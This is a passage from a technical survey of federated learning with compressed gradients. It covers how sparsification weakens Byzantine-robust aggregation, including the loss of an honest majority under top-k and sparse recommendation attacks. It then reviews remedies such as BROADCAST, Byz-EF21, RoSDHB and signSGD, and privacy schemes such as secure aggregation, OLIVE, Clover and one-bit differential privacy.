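*BROADCAST* compares plain averaging with a robust rule, the geometric median. This is the point with the smallest total distance to the clients' messages $m_i$:

$$\text{geomed}(m_1, \dots, m_N) = \arg\min_v \sum_{i=1}^{N} \|v - m_i\|$$

A message pulls on this point equally hard from any distance, so a minority cannot drag it arbitrarily far.

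The comparison rests on two theorems about unbiased compressors, whose error parameter $\delta$ is $d/k - 1$ for random-k. Both assume that the loss has a single minimum, at weights $w^*$, and that its curvature lies between $\mu$ and $L$. Let $\sigma^2$ bound the variance of a client's gradient from batch to batch, and let $\zeta^2$ bound how much honest clients' gradients differ because their data differ. If every client is honest and the server averages, then

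$$\mathbb{E}\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{2\eta\mu L}{\mu + L}\right)^t A + \frac{\sigma^2 + \zeta^2}{\mu L}, \qquad \eta \le \frac{2}{(\mu + L)(1 + \delta)},$$

where $A$ depends on the starting point. The first term fades as training goes on and the second is the final error. Compression affects only the limit on the learning rate $\eta$, so training takes smaller steps but its final error has the same bound.

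The second theorem covers $f$ malicious clients, fewer than half of the total, and a server that uses the geometric median. With $\eta \le \mu/(2L^2)$ and another constant $A'$,

$$\mathbb{E}\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le (1 - \eta\mu)^t A' + \frac{4C^2}{\mu^2}\left(\sigma^2 + \zeta^2 + \delta G^2\right), \qquad C = \frac{2(N - f)}{N - 2f}.$$

Here $G^2$ bounds the expected squared norm of an honest gradient. Compression noise now adds $\delta G^2$ to the final error, and reducing the step size does not remove it. For random-k at the sparsity used in Deep Gradient Compression, $\delta$ is 999.

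Most of the increase comes from the median. Even with no attackers, $C^2$ is 4 and the compression term is still present. Five attackers among 100 clients raise $C^2$ only to about 4.5.

If each client's compressed gradient is correct on average, the mean of those gradients is too, but their median may not be. Suppose one entry of the gradient is 1 for every client, and each client sends 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The mean across many clients is close to 1, and its errors tend to cancel over rounds. The entry-by-entry median is 0 in nearly every round, so running more rounds does not correct the error.

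The geometric median copes better with this case, but compression gives attackers more leverage over it. Suppose 95 honest clients have exactly the same gradient $g$ and five attackers collude. Without compression, the 95 honest messages sit at a single point, and the attackers cannot move the median away from it. Now let each honest client send a random thousandth of its entries, scaled up by 1,000. If $g$ is spread over many entries, each honest message is about $\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 32$ times as long as $g$ and almost perpendicular to the others. The median lies among them, roughly 32 gradient lengths from each. Five attackers pulling in one direction can shift it by about

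$$32 \times \frac{5}{95} \approx 1.7$$

gradient lengths before the honest pulls balance theirs. That is further than the honest gradient would have moved it. Attackers who must obey the same sparsity limit have to concentrate the shift on the few entries they send.

A different robust rule would not solve the problem. The usual guarantee is that the squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance among honest messages. Gupta and colleagues show that the smallest possible $\kappa$ is $f/(N - 2f)$ for $f$ attackers among $N$ clients, or about 0.056 for five attackers among 100 clients. The variance in this example is $999\|g\|^2$, so even the best rule only guarantees an error of at most about $7.4\|g\|$.

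The wider spread also helps the A Little Is Enough attack. In the example where each client sends 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, the values have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. An attacker can send −0.5, which is half a standard deviation below the mean. This value has the wrong sign but is closer to the mean than an honest 10.

### Losing the honest majority

Top-k creates a more basic problem, since most clients send nothing for most entries. Suppose 100 clients each send 0.1% of their entries and five of them are malicious. If the honest clients' choices are spread evenly, a given entry receives an average of

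$$95 \times 0.001 = 0.095$$

honest values. No honest client sends a value for about 91% of the entries. The five attackers can agree on which entries to send, and on those they have a majority unless at least five honest clients happen to send the same one. The probability of that is about one in 19 million.

When some clients' values are missing, the server can take the median of the values it received or count each missing value as zero.

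| Values sent for one entry | Median over senders | Median counting zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Five malicious values of −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Five malicious values of −10, one honest 0.02 | −10 | 0 |
| One honest 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Nothing | No change | 0 |

Taking the median of an entry over only the clients that sent it lets attackers set the entry to whatever value they want. It also lets a single honest client set an entry alone, without averaging its noise with anyone else's. Counting unsent entries as zeros blocks the attackers, but the model would stop learning, because at least half the clients would have to send an entry before its median could move.

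Plain averaging would limit the damage here to −0.5, since it divides the sum of the five malicious values by 100 clients, but the attackers could send larger values. They also do not need to target the same entries. If each attacker picks different ones, honest clients will send no values for most of them, and the five attackers together can control about 0.45% of the weights in each round instead of 0.1%.

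For 95 honest clients to outnumber five attackers on an average entry, each honest client would have to send more than $5/95$, or 5.3%, of its gradient, which is over 50 times the share that Deep Gradient Compression sends. Real clients do not choose entries entirely at random, and popular entries will have more honest senders. But the overlap that Fang and colleagues measured among 16 GPUs was only slightly above chance, so for some networks it is reasonable to treat the choices as evenly spread. SparseFed avoids the problem by selecting entries after combining full updates, but this does not reduce upload traffic.

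### When updates are sparse by nature

Recommendation systems have this problem even without compression. *Rethinking Byzantine Robustness in Federated Recommendation from Sparse Aggregation Perspective* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) studies systems in which each client is one user and the model keeps a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every item. A user's update contains useful gradients only for items the user has bought, clicked on or rated. For all other items, the gradient is zero or missing.

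Zhang and colleagues point out that counting those zeros would pull the embeddings towards zero, so they aggregate each item separately over the users who have a gradient for it. Protection therefore varies by item. If $x$ honest users and $\tilde{n}$ malicious ones send gradients for an item, a median fails once $\tilde{n}$ exceeds $x$, however many honest users there are in the whole system.

Most items have few users. In a dataset from Steam, a shop for computer games, 97% of items have fewer than 200 interactions. An attacker who controls 5% of the clients can send up to 197 malicious gradients for each item, enough to outnumber those from honest users on nearly all of these items. If every client had a gradient for every item, the same attacker would have little effect on a median of the gradients.

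A client that sends gradients for the entire catalogue would look suspicious, so the attack, called Spattack, also has versions that limit how many items each malicious client sends gradients for. Other versions assume that the attacker cannot see honest users' gradients. Zhang and colleagues report that a few malicious clients can stop training from converging even when the server uses robust aggregation. Fake clients are easy to create in this setting because an attacker can register new accounts.

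The remedy for missing values depends on why they are missing. A client that uses top-k has a full gradient but withholds most of it, so a different protocol can collect other entries or store earlier ones. Changing the protocol does not help when a user has never interacted with a game, because the user has no gradient for it.

### Comparing estimates instead of messages

The remedy in *BROADCAST* is to compress the difference between a client's gradient and a reference vector that the client and the server both store. Client $i$ and the server start with the same vector $h_i$. In each round, the client sends $Q(g_i - h_i)$, where $Q$ is an unbiased compressor, and the server reconstructs the gradient as

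$$\hat{g}_i = h_i + Q(g_i - h_i).$$

Both then update the reference in the same way:

$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \beta\,Q(g_i - h_i)$$

The server takes the geometric median of the reconstructions $\hat{g}_i$. If a client's gradient changes slowly, $h_i$ approaches it, and the compression error shrinks because it is proportional to the difference between the two rather than to the whole gradient.

Random-k is an example of how this restores the majority. Suppose the client sends 10% of its entries, scaled up by 10, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Whenever the client sends an entry, the two factors cancel and the reference for that entry becomes equal to the current gradient. The server therefore has a remembered value for every client at every entry, instead of a zero or a gap. After 44 rounds, each client will have refreshed about 99% of its entries. If it sent only 0.1% of its entries per round, that would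 take about 4,600 rounds, and many of the remembered values would be out of date.

Ordinary SGD gradients keep varying throughout training because each batch contains different examples. *BROADCAST* therefore adds SAGA, which stores the most recent gradient for every training example. When a client draws an example, it computes the new gradient, subtracts the stored gradient for that example, and adds the average of all its stored gradients. The result stays correct on average, and its variance falls as training converges. However, a client training a ResNet-50 on 1,000 images would have to store about 100 gigabytes of gradients.

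The experiments on logistic regression used 50 honest clients and 20 malicious ones, and the models had only 54 or 112 weights. Every client sent 10% of its entries. Honest clients chose them at random, while malicious ones used top-k to make their attacks stronger. When the server applied the median directly to compressed gradients, training had large errors under two attacks, one that reversed and tripled the honest average and one that tried to cancel it. With difference compression and SAGA, training withstood both attacks as well as random noise. It did slightly better than the uncompressed version because the attackers also had to send sparse messages.

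In a further test, 180 honest clients and 20 malicious ones trained a small network on MNIST digits. *BROADCAST* reached high accuracy under all three attacks. An older defence, which discards the longest messages, lost about eight percentage points of accuracy under a weak version of the sign-reversing attack because it could not remove all the malicious messages.

The theory behind these results is weaker than it looks. The final error no longer contains $\sigma^2$ or $\delta G^2$, and *BROADCAST* describes this as compression for free. But the proof requires

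$$\delta C^2 \le \frac{\mu^2}{56 L^2}.$$

Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022) point out in *Variance Reduction Is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers* that this permits almost no compression. If $\mu/L$ is 0.001 and there are no attackers, $\delta$ can be at most $4.5 \times 10^{-9}$, so a client training a model with fewer than about 220 million weights would have to send every entry. The experiments used a $\delta$ of 9, which the theorem does not allow for any loss function.

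The server needs a reference vector for every client, and a phone that takes part only once has no useful reference. The vectors also let a curious server build up a nearly complete gradient for each client that takes part regularly, which could undo whatever privacy the sparse messages provided.

### Fewer restrictions on clients and compressors

Gorbunov and colleagues proposed Byz-VR-MARINA, in which clients usually send the compressed change in their gradient since the previous step. Each client computes this change by comparing the gradients of the same batch at the old and new weights, and the server adds it to the previous combined gradient. As the steps get smaller, the changes shrink and honest messages move closer together. With a small probability $p$ in each round, all clients instead send an uncompressed gradient computed on their whole dataset.

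The proof covers the non-convex losses of neural networks and any unbiased compressor. If honest clients all have the same data, training can reach any desired accuracy despite the attackers. If their data differ, an error proportional to $\zeta^2/p$ remains. At 99.9% sparsity, $p$ would be at most about one in a thousand. At that rate, the occasional full messages would double the average traffic, and the factor $1/p$ could make the remaining error a thousand times larger.

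The main experiment was small. It used logistic regression with four honest clients and one attacker, and every client had the full dataset. Byz-VR-MARINA converged steadily towards the optimum under all four attacks, both without compression and when clients sent 10% of their entries. No other method tested converged as fast.

*Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning* found that much of the remaining error arose because Byz-VR-MARINA adds every honest client's change to the previous combined gradient, which already contains the attackers' influence. If the server instead adds each change to that client's own last estimate, the factor $1/p$ disappears from the error. Byz-DASHA-PAGE does this and also removes the need for uncompressed messages, although clients must still occasionally compute a gradient on all their data. In tests with 13 honest clients and three attackers,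 it converged faster and fluctuated less than Byz-VR-MARINA.

The same paper introduced Byz-EF21, which works with biased compressors such as top-k. The client sends $c_i = \text{top-}k(g_i - h_i)$, and both client and server add $c_i$ to their copies of $h_i$. The server applies its robust rule to these reference vectors. Suppose $h_i$ starts at zero, a client's gradient stays at (0.9, 0.4, −0.1, 0.2), and the client may send one entry per round. The server's copy becomes (0.9, 0, 0, 0), then (0.9, 0.4, 0, 0), then (0.9, 0.4, 0, 0.2), and matches the gradient exactly after the fourth round.

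Byz-EF21 uses a form of error feedback that lets the server compare all clients at every entry. The memory in Deep Gradient Compression doesn't allow this, because each client sends sums of old gradients and the server has no complete estimate for any client. The proof for Byz-EF21 requires each client to compute its gradient on its entire dataset in every round, which is impractical for large datasets.

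Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering*, removed that requirement. Their clients use ordinary small batches and smooth the gradients with momentum before compressing:

$$v_i \leftarrow (1 - a)\,v_i + a\,g_i, \qquad c_i = \text{top-}k(v_i - h_i), \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i + c_i$$

When $a$ is small, the momentum $v_i$ averages over many batches, so honest clients' vectors become more alike. The final error is bounded by $18\kappa\zeta^2$, the same order as the best possible error without compression.

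Liu and colleagues tested a small convolutional network on FEMNIST characters, with nine attackers among 20 clients and 10% of entries sent. Before aggregation, the server averaged each client's vector with its nearest neighbours, which makes robust rules more reliable. With the geometric median as the aggregation rule, the model reached 80.4% accuracy without attackers and between 77.5% and 78.0% under three of the attacks. A Little Is Enough, the most damaging attack, reduced accuracy to 70.8%. The new method beat the older ones under both attacks for which the comparison includes accuracy curves. However, it used top-k while the others used random-k, so part of its advantage may come from the compressor.

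*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* introduces Byz-DM21, which smooths the gradients twice. With a small $a$, this roughly halves the variance of the estimate that each client compresses. The basic version needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds to bring the gradient's norm down to $\varepsilon$, and a version with extra variance reduction needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$. In a test with eight attackers among 20 clients, both versions converged quickly under all four attacks, and the version with extra variance reduction kept honest messages closest together.

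The bound for the basic version of double momentum is not clearly better than the one for single momentum. For long runs, its main term is proportional to $(\kappa + 1)^{3/2}$, while the corresponding term for Liu and colleagues' single-momentum method is proportional to $\kappa + 1/(N - f)$. With five attackers among 100 clients, and ignoring constants, the single-momentum term is about 16 times smaller. Double momentum improves other terms, which matter more in shorter runs.

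### Making every client send the same entries

Gupta and colleagues' method, RoSDHB, restores the honest majority more directly. In each round, the server picks $k$ random positions and all clients send their values at those positions. With 95 honest clients and five attackers, every entry the server receives has 95 honest values. An attacker also cannot choose which weights to target.

The server scales client $i$'s values up by $d/k$ to get a vector $\tilde{g}_i$, which is zero everywhere else. It keeps a separate momentum for each client and applies the robust rule to the momentums:

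$$m_i \leftarrow a\,m_i + (1 - a)\,\tilde{g}_i, \qquad w \leftarrow w - \eta\,F(m_1, \dots, m_N)$$

If all clients keep the same $k$ of $d$ randomly drawn positions, honest clients with identical gradients $g$ send identical compressed messages, so the variance among them is zero. If each client drew its positions independently, the variance would be $(d/k - 1)\|g\|^2$. With shared positions, however, the clients also have the same compression errors, so momentum has to average these out over many rounds.

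The experiments compared RoSDHB with Byz-DASHA-PAGE, using ten honest clients and a trimmed mean. On MNIST, with a network of 12,000 weights and at most 10% of entries sent, RoSDHB reached over 92.5% accuracy and Byz-DASHA-PAGE about 88.5%. When the honest clients' data differed strongly, RoSDHB reached 93.7% and Byz-DASHA-PAGE 71.9%. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 of 11 million weights, RoSDHB reached over 70% in 300 rounds and Byz-DASHA-PAGE about 44%. Both are well below the 90% or more that this kind of network can reach when fully trained, so the CIFAR-10 test mainly measures speed early in training.

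Even with shared positions, RoSDHB needed more rounds when clients sent fewer entries, and the increase was larger when there were more attackers. The ResNet-18 tests used mild compression, with clients sending at least a quarter of their entries, compared with 0.1% in Deep Gradient Compression.

### What the proofs promise

The table compares the methods when each client sends $k$ of its $d$ entries. The third column shows how the worst-case number of rounds grows with compression when clients compute exact gradients and some clients are attackers. The fourth column gives, up to constants, the part of the final error that comes from differences in the clients' data.

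| Method | Compressors covered | Growth in rounds | Final error | Main burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BROADCAST | Unbiased, almost lossless | $(d/k)^{3/2}$ | $\kappa(1 + \delta)\zeta^2$ | A stored gradient per example |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | Unbiased | $(d/k)^{3/2}$ | $\kappa\zeta^2/p$ | Occasional uncompressed messages |
| Byz-DASHA-PAGE | Unbiased | $d/k$ | $\kappa\zeta^2$ | Occasional gradients on all data |
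| Byz-EF21 | Biased, including top-k | $d/k$ | $(\kappa + \sqrt{\kappa})\zeta^2$ | Gradients on all data in every round |
| Liu and colleagues' method | Biased, including top-k | $d/k$ | $\kappa\zeta^2$ | A reference vector per client |
| RoSDHB | Random-k, shared positions | $d/k$ | $\kappa\zeta^2$ | A momentum per client on the server |
| Byz-DM21 | Biased, including top-k | $d/k$ | $\kappa\zeta^2$ | A second momentum on each client |

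Some final error is unavoidable when clients have different data, with or without compression, because an attacker can behave like an honest client with unusual data and the server cannot tell them apart. Gorbunov and colleagues cite an earlier proof that no method can reduce the error below a level proportional to $\zeta^2$ and the share of attackers.

The growth in rounds matters more because it can cancel out the traffic that compression saves. Each message is $d/k$ times smaller, so if training needs $d/k$ times as many rounds, the total traffic does not fall. With the exponent of $3/2$, it rises. These are worst cases, and some of the bounds are looser than the table suggests. When clients use small batches, the main term for Liu and colleagues' method does not depend on compression. Byz-DASHA-PAGE multiplies $d/k$ by a factor that becomes small when there are many clients and few attackers.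 In Gupta and colleagues' tests, sending fewer entries sometimes reduced the total traffic and sometimes did not.

The constants in the proofs are also too large for the results to predict real training. Gupta and colleagues' theorem requires a learning rate of at most $k/(23{,}200\,dL)$. At 0.1% density ($k/d = 0.001$), that is more than 23 million times smaller than $1/L$, a typical limit for ordinary gradient descent.

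All the proofs hold for any number of attackers below half if $\zeta^2$ bounds the differences between clients throughout training. The limit can be much lower if clients differ more when the gradient is large. Suppose the average squared difference can reach $\zeta^2 + B^2\|\nabla L\|^2$, where $\nabla L$ is now the gradient of the honest clients' average loss. Gupta and colleagues then require $\kappa B^2 \le 1/7$. With $B = 1$ and the best possible $\kappa$, their theorem covers at most one attacker in every nine clients. For Byz-VR-MARINA, the tolerated share also shrinks in proportion to $p$. Byz-DASHA-PAGE removes this restriction.

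None of these methods would be easy to use in the largest open training runs. With 20 clients training a model the size of Covenant-72B, the server would need about 5.8 terabytes to store one vector of 32-bit numbers per client.

### One vote per entry

SignSGD with majority vote needs no memory for individual clients and never loses the majority to missing values, because every client votes on every entry. Each vote is plus or minus one, so an attacker gains nothing by scaling up its gradient. In one round, a group of attackers can at most move each weight one step in the wrong direction.

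The vote works well when honest clients mostly agree. Suppose each honest client has a 60% chance of having the correct sign for an entry, independently of the others. With 95 honest clients and no attackers, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Adding five attackers who always vote for the wrong sign lowers this to about 91%. But with 40 attackers among 100 clients, at least 51 of the 60 honest clients would have to vote correctly, which almost never happens.

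Attackers have the most influence over weights on which honest clients are evenly split. If 95 honest clients vote at random and five attackers always vote for an increase, the weight rises by an average of 0.39 steps per round. Honest gradients will start to counteract the change once it raises the loss, but until then the attackers can move the weight steadily without sending anything unusual.

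The vote can also go wrong without any malicious clients if honest clients have different data. Suppose six clients have a gradient of −0.1 for a weight and four have a gradient of 1. The average is 0.34, so the weight should fall, but the clients vote six to four to raise it. The guarantee for majority vote doesn't cover such cases because, according to Gupta and colleagues, it requires all honest gradients to follow the same distribution, with a single peak. That might be roughly true in a datacentre where all machines draw from one dataset, but it is much less likely for hospitals or phones.

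In *BROADCAST*'s logistic regression tests, signSGD failed under nearly all the attacks and did not converge even without them. It was unstable on MNIST. These tests used a constant learning rate, which especially hurts signSGD because each weight moves by a full step even when its gradient is almost zero. A learning rate that falls over time might have improved the results without attackers, but it would not correct a vote in which most honest clients send the wrong sign.

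## How can compressed updates be given a real privacy guarantee?

A real privacy guarantee for compressed updates requires both cryptography that hides each client's message and random noise that limits what the combined update reveals. Neither works with the usual form of top-k. The cryptography requires all clients to send the same positions, but top-k clients choose different ones, and their choices depend on private data.

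### Masks that have to line up

In secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask for every entry in their updates. One client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it. Sums wrap around at a fixed limit, so a masked value is equally likely to be any number below that limit. Suppose clients A, B and C have the values 5, 3 and −2 for one weight, and the limit is 100. A and B share the mask 40, A and C share 17, and B and C share 62.

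| Client | Calculation | Message |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 40 + 17 | 62 |
| B | 3 − 40 + 62 | 25 |
| C | −2 − 17 − 62 = −81 | 19 |

The messages add up to 106, which wraps around to 6. That is the correct total, and the server learns nothing else.

Now suppose −2 is not among C's largest entries, so C sends nothing for this weight. The other two messages add up to 87 instead of 8, because C's halves of two masks are missing. The server could ask for those masks and subtract them, but if A alone had sent the entry, this would reveal A's value of 5. *Sparsified Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2021) warns that removing the masks would expose individual clients' models to the server. If 100 clients each choose 0.1% of the entries independently, about 95% of the entries that anyone sends come from a single client.

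C could send its masks with a value of zero, which would make the total correct. But then every client would send a number for every weight, so compression would save nothing.

### Giving every client the same positions

The simplest solution is for all clients to use the same random positions, as in RoSDHB, so that the masks cancel, but this slows learning. Xu, Zheng and Hua (2025), in *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning*, compared this method with top-k selection on MNIST digits, with clients sending 0.5% of their entries. Top-k passed 90% accuracy within 10 rounds, while shared random positions reached only about 70% after 45. Random selection updates only about 20% of the weights in 45 rounds, and the comparison does not mention an error memory, which could have kept the unsent part of each update.

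Clients could instead send the entries at every position that any of them has chosen. With 100 clients and little overlap, each would send about 9.5% of all entries, roughly 95 times as much as under ordinary top-k. Other schemes choose common positions using a public dataset, which has to resemble the clients' private data. *Sparsified Secure Aggregation* lets each pair of clients agree on its own random positions, but clients still can't use top-k to choose which entries to send.

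### Sorting inside protected hardware

OLIVE, the system in which Kato and colleagues showed that memory accesses reveal a client's classes, also includes a defence against this leak. Its protected server program adds up the clients' encrypted top-k updates using memory accesses that don't depend on the positions of the selected values.

Suppose a model has four weights and three clients send 5 for weight 2, 3 for weight 2 and −2 for weight 4. The program takes these steps:

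1. It adds a zero for every weight, so that each position appears at least once.
2. It sorts the list by position, giving 1:0, 2:0, 2:5, 2:3, 3:0, 4:0, 4:−2.
3. It goes through the list once, keeping a running total for each position. It writes the total at the position's last item and turns the earlier items into dummies. The real items are now 1:0, 2:8, 3:0 and 4:−2.
4. It sorts again to move the dummies to the end, and returns the first four items.

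The sorting method compares the same pairs of memory locations whatever they contain, so someone watching the memory sees the same sequence of accesses for any updates of the same size.

With 100 clients each sending 1% of their entries, the program took a few seconds for a model with a million weights, more than ten times faster than a method based on PathORAM, a general-purpose technique for hiding memory accesses. Speed depends heavily on memory. Kato and colleagues' processor had 96 MB of protected memory available, and one test with thousands of clients needed 122 MB. Processing the clients in groups of about 100 cut the time from 290 seconds to about 10. Grouping would not be enough for ResNet-50, because the list contains at least one 8-byte item per weight and would therefore take up at least 204 MB.

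Clients must also trust the chip maker. Some known attacks can read protected memory directly, and OLIVE relies on the chip maker's updates to stop them.

### Clover's three servers

Xu and colleagues' system, Clover, replaces the protected processor with three servers run by separate organisations. The client splits each of its $k$ values into three random numbers that add up to the value and gives each server a different pair, so no server can work out the value alone.

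To hide the positions, the client moves its $k$ values to the front of the list and uses three successive shuffles to describe how to put them back. It picks the last two shuffles at random and calculates the first so that the three together put every value in the right place. Suppose a model has six weights and the client wants to send 5 for weight 2 and −2 for weight 4.

| Step | Servers that know the shuffle | Position of 5 | Position of −2 |
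|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 2 |
| First shuffle | 2 and 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Second shuffle | 1 and 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Third shuffle | 1 and 3 | 2 | 4 |

Each server doesn't know one of the shuffles, so none can trace the values to their final positions. After each shuffle, the two servers that performed it replace the random numbers with new ones that have the same total, and send the third server its share. The servers then add up all clients' shuffled lists without seeing the actual values in any of them.

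The client sends the two random shuffles as short seeds, and for the first shuffle it sends only the destinations of its $k$ values. In total it uploads about eight 61-bit numbers (488 bits) per value, compared with 48 bits in Deep Gradient Compression's format. At 0.1% density, the best possible compression ratio falls from 667 to about 66.

The load on the servers is much higher, because they handle a full-length list for every client. The table shows the load for one round with ten clients and a ResNet-18 of 11 million weights, over simulated links of 100 megabits per second.

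| Cost at 0.1% density | All servers follow the protocol | One server may cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Upload, all clients together | 6.5 MB | 6.5 MB |
| Traffic between servers, per server | 1,950 MB | 5,200 MB |
| Server time | 185 s | 675 s |
| Computing time per client | 14 s | 32 s |

Sending more entries raises the clients' upload but barely changes the other overheads. Traffic between servers grows with the number of clients times the number of weights, so 100 clients training a ResNet-50 would generate roughly 45 GB per server each round, even without the checks for cheating. Clover is therefore practical only if the servers have much faster connections than the clients.

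The privacy guarantee of Xu and colleagues' scheme fails if two servers collude. The stronger version detects a single server that tampers with the shuffles, the totals or the noise, but the paper does not address malicious clients.

Updates can also be combined without a server. *Secure Aggregation with Top-K Sparsification in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Tang, Zhu and Tang, 2026) describes a method in which each client hides the positions of the entries it sends with a secret shuffle and their values with random masks. The other clients hold encoded pieces of both, which let them recover only the total. In experiments, sending 1% of the entries gave accuracy comparable to sending full gradients. But the clients have to distribute the pieces beforehand, and the amount of data this takes grows with the square of the model's size. With a million weights, and the pieces split into ten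 blocks, each client would send about 200 billion numbers to every other client.

### Noise before or after compression

Hiding individual messages does not make the total safe, because most nonzero entries in a very sparse total each come unchanged from a single client. The server doesn't know which client sent them, but it can search for images that would produce these values.

Differential privacy can limit what the total reveals. Formally, if $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ by one person's data, the procedure $M$ that produces the output must satisfy, for every set of outputs $S$,

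$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Any later calculation that does not use the private data again preserves the guarantee. A client can therefore add noise to its update and then prune or round the result freely.

Adding noise before compression is safe but usually leaves little useful signal for training. Suppose a client clips its update to norm $C$ and adds noise with standard deviation $C$ to each of $d$ entries. The noise is then at least $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as a typical entry, or about 5,000 times for ResNet-50. Top-k would mostly select the entries with the largest noise.

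Choosing the top $k$ entries first and adding noise only to their values can break the privacy guarantee. Suppose a client can send only one entry of its gradient (0.9, 0.4, −0.1, 0.2), so it sends the first. If one more training example raises the second entry to 1.0, the client sends the second instead. The position then reveals that the example was present, however much noise the client adds to the value. Without the example, the probability of sending the second entry is zero, so no finite $\varepsilon$ bounds the ratio of the two probabilities.

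The client can also randomize the choice of which coordinates to send, but this uses part of the privacy budget. In Xu and colleagues' tests, FedSel, which takes this approach, reached only about 70% accuracy on MNIST after 5,000 rounds, with a total $\varepsilon$ of 10,000, which is too large to give meaningful privacy protection.

Choosing positions at random avoids this problem. In *SSTQ* (Javanmard, Woodruff and Mirrokni, 2026), each client first spreads its update evenly over a somewhat longer list of numbers. It then picks one position at random, rounds the value there to one of a few levels, and sometimes replaces that level with another. For ResNet-50, with two levels and a list twice as long as the gradient, the whole message would be 27 bits.

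The guarantee holds even if the server reads every message, but each message contains very little information. At $\varepsilon = 1$ with two levels, the bound on the squared error is at least $4.7d$ times the largest allowed squared norm of an update. Averaging over $n$ clients divides the error by $n$, but reducing the bound for ResNet-50 to that squared norm would take about 120 million clients. The error is this large mainly because each message is protected separately, and for a fixed $\varepsilon$ no method that does this can have error that grows more slowly with $d$.

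Clover needs less noise because the servers add it to the sum of the clients' updates. They add noise to every weight, including those no client sent, because an exact zero would reveal that no client had chosen that weight. Each server adds enough noise that the sum stays protected even if one server subtracts its own share.

With a total $\varepsilon$ of 6.59 and 0.5% density, Clover reached about 97% accuracy on MNIST, close to a method that sends full updates to a trusted server. A method using shared random positions reached about 80%. But these tests set $\delta$ to 0.01 with 100 clients, and that privacy guarantee is too weak because a system that published one randomly chosen client's data would meet it. The accuracy is also hard to explain, because with these settings the noise vector in each round is about 64 times as long as the largest possible sum of the ten clipped updates.

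### Accounting for error feedback

If a client samples 1% of its examples for each batch, standard privacy accounting allows less noise because any given example is usually absent from the batch. This reduction doesn't apply with error feedback, because the stored compression error may still contain information from examples in earlier batches.

Deep Gradient Compression creates a second problem by clipping gradients before they enter the memory. With a momentum factor of 0.9, one gradient can contribute up to

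$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots = 10$$

times its clipped size to later messages. Noise matched to the clipping limit could therefore be ten times too small.

A client can avoid both problems by adding noise to each gradient before storing it. The error memory then holds only protected values, but it also accumulates noise. If the guarantee covers all of a client's data rather than single examples, the client can instead clip the finished message and count every round it takes part in. Clover clips the finished message but has no error memory.

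Private training limits the size of updates, which distorts them, and error feedback can also correct this distortion. *First Provable Guarantees for Practical Private FL* (2025) uses error feedback for this purpose, replacing the compressor with a smooth form of normalisation. Sampling a few clients per round then reduces the noise required for privacy.

Privacy losses normally add up over rounds, with or without a memory. *Local Differential Privacy via Dynamic Quantization in Distributed Online Stochastic Optimization* (2026) proves that a random quantiser whose levels change during training can give a guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0$ and a fixed $\delta$ over an unlimited number of rounds.

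### Using the rounding as the noise

The usual form of random rounding does not provide differential privacy, even though it makes a client's message unpredictable. With levels at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, a client can round 0.3 to 0.25 but never rounds 0.6 to 0.25, so a message of 0.25 rules out 0.6. *Randomized Quantization is All You Need for Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Youn, Hu and colleagues, 2023) fixes this by extending the range of levels and randomly removing some before rounding, so that any value can be rounded to any level.

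PRoBit+, from Lan, Xiao and Zhang (2025), in *One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning*, needs only two levels. For an entry $u$ and a bound $b$ larger than any client's entry, the client sends one bit:

$$\Pr[c = 1] = \frac{b + u}{2b}, \qquad \Pr[c = -1] = \frac{b - u}{2b}$$

The server counts the clients that sent 1, called $N_+$, and estimates the average entry as

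$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{2N_+ - N}{N}\,b.$$

If $b = 1$ and 100 clients all have the value 0.2, each sends 1 with probability 0.6. About 60 will send 1, so the estimate is $(120 - 100)/100 = 0.2$. With $b = 10$, the probability is only 0.51, so a single bit reveals less, but the estimate is about ten times noisier.

To see how $b$ sets the guarantee, suppose that changing one training example moves the entry by $v$. The log of the ratio between the two probabilities of sending 1 is then

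$$\ln\left(1 + \frac{v}{b + u}\right) \le \frac{|v|}{b + u}.$$

Let $\Delta$ be the most that one example can change the whole update, adding up the absolute changes in all entries. If $b + u$ is at least $\Delta/\varepsilon$ for every entry, these terms add up to at most $\varepsilon$. A similar calculation covers the other bit, and both conditions hold if

$$b \ge \max|u| + \left(1 + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)\Delta.$$

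Lan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 10% of them malicious. The table gives the final accuracy after 300 rounds. The last column gives results for a geometric median of full-precision updates, without privacy protection.

| Attack | PRoBit+, no privacy | PRoBit+, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per round | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 57.7% | 56.7% | 63.1% |
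| Reversed update, five times as large | 51.1% | 49.9% | 64.2% |
| Updates that cancel the honest ones | 49.0% | 46.8% | 64.0% |
| Copies of one honest update | 56.7% | 58.1% | 63.9% |

The privacy protection seems to do almost no harm here, but the stated $\varepsilon$ is misleading because it covers only one round. Simple addition over 300 rounds gives a total of 30. The more serious problem is that Lan and colleagues assumed a $\Delta$ of 0.0002. Spread over 11 million weights, that lets one example change each weight by only about $2 \times 10^{-11}$ on average, which is less than the precision of a 32-bit number near 0.01. If one example actually changed each weight by a millionth, $\Delta$ would be about 11 and $b$ would have to exceed 120. The estimate from 50 clients would then typically be off by about 17 per weight, and the model could not learn.

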